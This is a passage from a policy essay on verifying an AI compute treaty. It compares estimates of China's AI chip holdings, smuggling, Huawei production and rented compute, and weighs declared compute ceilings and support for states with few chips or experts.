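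Without the rented chips, which are outside China, the total is about 1.8 million. The official figure for the end of 2025 is about 12% lower. The rough match is encouraging, but the official figure might include old or weak chips that ChinaTalk left out, and nobody outside the government knows whether it includes smuggled chips.

### Why the estimates differ

Smuggling is the hardest part to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. Compared with ChinaTalk, Epoch assumed that smugglers had moved more of the newest chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

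Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The true total would be about 375,000 if investigators had found 80% of the diverted chips, and 3 million if they had found only 10%. Epoch considered detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, with a median of 25%. It then lowered its estimates because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and combined them with separate evidence from the market for smuggled chips inside the country. Even so, at the upper end of its range, most of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled.

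Estimates of China's own production depend on which component is scarcest. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. The Institute for Progress estimated a much lower 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, according to the Hudson Institute. If each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, that is equivalent to 155,000 to 400,000 H100s.

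SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives a far higher theoretical figure for Huawei's output. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, could make tens of millions of dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) a year if it gave all its advanced production lines to Huawei's Ascend chips. But a finished chip also needs memory, and Epoch thinks the shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that most advanced AI chips need. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch's forecast, only 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and 750,000 use a slower type of memory.

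In a negotiation, China could cite the 240,000 chips to argue that it will stay far behind, and a rival could cite the tens of millions of dies to argue that China is about to catch up. Both accounts would be incomplete, and an assessor could narrow the gap between them by asking for data on memory purchases and production as well as the number of dies.

Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad also differ. Rented compute makes up 36% of China's total in ChinaTalk's estimate, roughly 30% according to an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, and nearly a quarter according to the Institute for Progress. The new US rules could sharply reduce these rentals. A treaty would have to decide whether to count rented chips toward the country that uses them or the one that hosts them. On ChinaTalk's figures, China's total is 2.8 million if they count toward the user and 1.8 million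 if they count toward the host.

These totals are all based on the chips' peak speeds. ChinaTalk notes that Huawei's chips may not perform as advertised, and that Nvidia does not service large clusters of smuggled chips. A state could therefore truthfully claim to have less usable compute than its inventory suggests. The verifier could test that claim by running a standard job on a random sample of the chips.

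### What the Chinese figures can settle

Any of these estimates would refute a claim that China has too few chips to be worth inspecting. Even half the official total for the end of 2025 would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents, hundreds of times the few thousand chips at which Baker and colleagues' scheme starts to apply.

China would also struggle to argue that it could not spare chips for verification. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that the country's computing facilities were 71.4% utilised. The figure covers all facilities, so AI data centres might be busier, and some unused capacity is needed for repairs. But the rough estimate for re-running was only 0.02% of a million chips. China also has a national platform that can already direct some computing to where the government wants it. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent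 computing power* (2026) puts this computing at 110,000 PFLOPS, or about 110,000 H100-equivalents, and reports that the platform monitored 1,129 facilities. By the end of March the platform had connected about 72% of the country's AI capacity, so officials could probably draft much of a declaration from existing records.

The estimates can't show whether a particular cap would leave China too little compute, because that depends on what the treaty allows and how much compute those uses need. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes an education company's founder as saying that the November rules had hardly affected firms that build AI into their products, because few of them train their own models. If a treaty restricted only the largest training runs, a cap that hurt Tencent and DeepSeek might leave most Chinese users of AI unaffected.

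Part of the shortage also comes from the government's own decisions. Chinese officials want companies to buy Chinese chips and withheld permission for the H200s waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited by The Straits Times. If there really are 600,000 of these H200s, they would add about a third to ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China, since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. If a state refuses chips it could have, other states need not treat the resulting shortage as absolute.

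### Accepting the declared total as a ceiling

The theory of screening described earlier suggests that a state's claim to have only X chips could be tested by asking the state to accept X as its ceiling. This is an inference from the economics, not an established treaty proposal.

Suppose a state says it has 1.5 million chips. If that is true, a ceiling of 1.5 million takes nothing away from it today. If it has 2 million, it has to stop using 500,000 of them. At $3 per chip-hour, it would lose about $13 billion of computing a year, so it might ask for a higher ceiling and thus admit that it has more chips.

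The test works badly if the state expects its AI capacity to grow. Lin and Zhang (2026) reported in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* that China's official AI capacity rose 177% in the year to June 2026. Another year at that rate would take it from the equivalent of 2.2 million H100s to about 6 million. Even an honest government would refuse to give up that growth, so a refusal would not show that a government had hidden chips.

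A better offer would base the ceiling on the state's own forecast. If the state says that export controls and weak domestic production will limit its growth to 20% a year, the ceiling could rise by 20% a year. If the state believes its forecast, it would give up little by accepting. It could still fairly ask to reopen the agreement if other countries lifted their export controls.

A state with 2 million chips that is confident inspectors will never find 500,000 of them can accept a ceiling of 1.5 million and go on using them all. An honest state that expects to grow may refuse the same ceiling. Judged by their responses to the offer, the dishonest state would then look like the honest one. A declared ceiling is therefore useful only if the search for undeclared sites has a reasonable chance of success and the penalty is large enough to deter states from hiding chips.

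A state may leave smuggled chips out of its declaration to avoid embarrassment rather than to get round a limit. The treaty could bar anyone from using a declaration to punish past purchases, provided the state lists the chips by a certain date. The exporting country would have to agree, and it might worry about rewarding smugglers, but if it insists on punishment, it may never learn where the chips are.

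The ceiling also has to cover performance. If it covered only the number of chips, a state could replace its H100s with chips two and a half times as fast and stay under the ceiling. Even a ceiling on performance becomes less effective over time, because developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Baker and colleagues doubt that limits on a fixed amount of compute can work indefinitely.

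### States with few chips or experts

A ceiling at current holdings is least fair to states that have almost nothing. A country with 500 chips would be agreeing to stay at 500 while a rich one kept its million, so it could refuse even if it was hiding nothing. The treaty could avoid this by letting every state have up to, say, 5,000 chips, regardless of what it declares. A hundred states that used the whole allowance would have 500,000 chips in total, so the other parties would need to prevent them from pooling those chips for one large training run.

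Most states that claim to have too little compute would have little to verify. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small-scale computing from verification, partly because checking it would intrude on ordinary users. But a state that owns few chips may still host many. ChinaTalk's largest uncertainty about rented compute was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that it links to ByteDance and the American company Oracle. A host government could truthfully say it has no AI programme to inspect while a foreign company trained a very large model on its territory. The government's declaration should therefore cover every large cluster in the country, whoever owns it.

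Host governments may also lack people who can check what a foreign tenant is doing, but they could share inspectors through an international body. Baker and colleagues say a third-party verifier might be easier to trust than a rival state but slower to set up. They also suggest that weaker states could rely on powerful rival states to watch each other. That would help a small country know whether the United States or China was complying, but it wouldn't help it inspect a data centre within its own borders.

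States could avoid much of the cost by sharing equipment. The chips alone for a secure test facility would cost $30 million if it used 1,000 at $30,000 each, or $1.5 million per state if twenty states split the bill. Some governments would hesitate to send sensitive data abroad, so the states might have to put the facility in a country they all trusted, or send small sets of equipment to each data centre.

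A state that objects to a cap because its hospitals and universities need AI may not need chips of its own. Baker and colleagues include "benefit-sharing" among the rules that a treaty could contain and verifiers could check. One country would let others use a particular model, perhaps its best, over the internet, and the verifier would confirm that the answers came from that model. The recipient would still depend on the provider, which could cut off access in a dispute, so the recipient might reasonably want some chips as well.

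Other states can also test a claim by offering help. If a government says it would accept inspections but has no engineers to receive the inspectors, they can offer to pay for ten engineers and train them. If it declines, they can ask what else prevents inspections. A poor state might refuse in good faith because it fears that foreign-funded engineers would spy on it. It could address that fear by choosing the engineers itself or taking them from a country it trusts.
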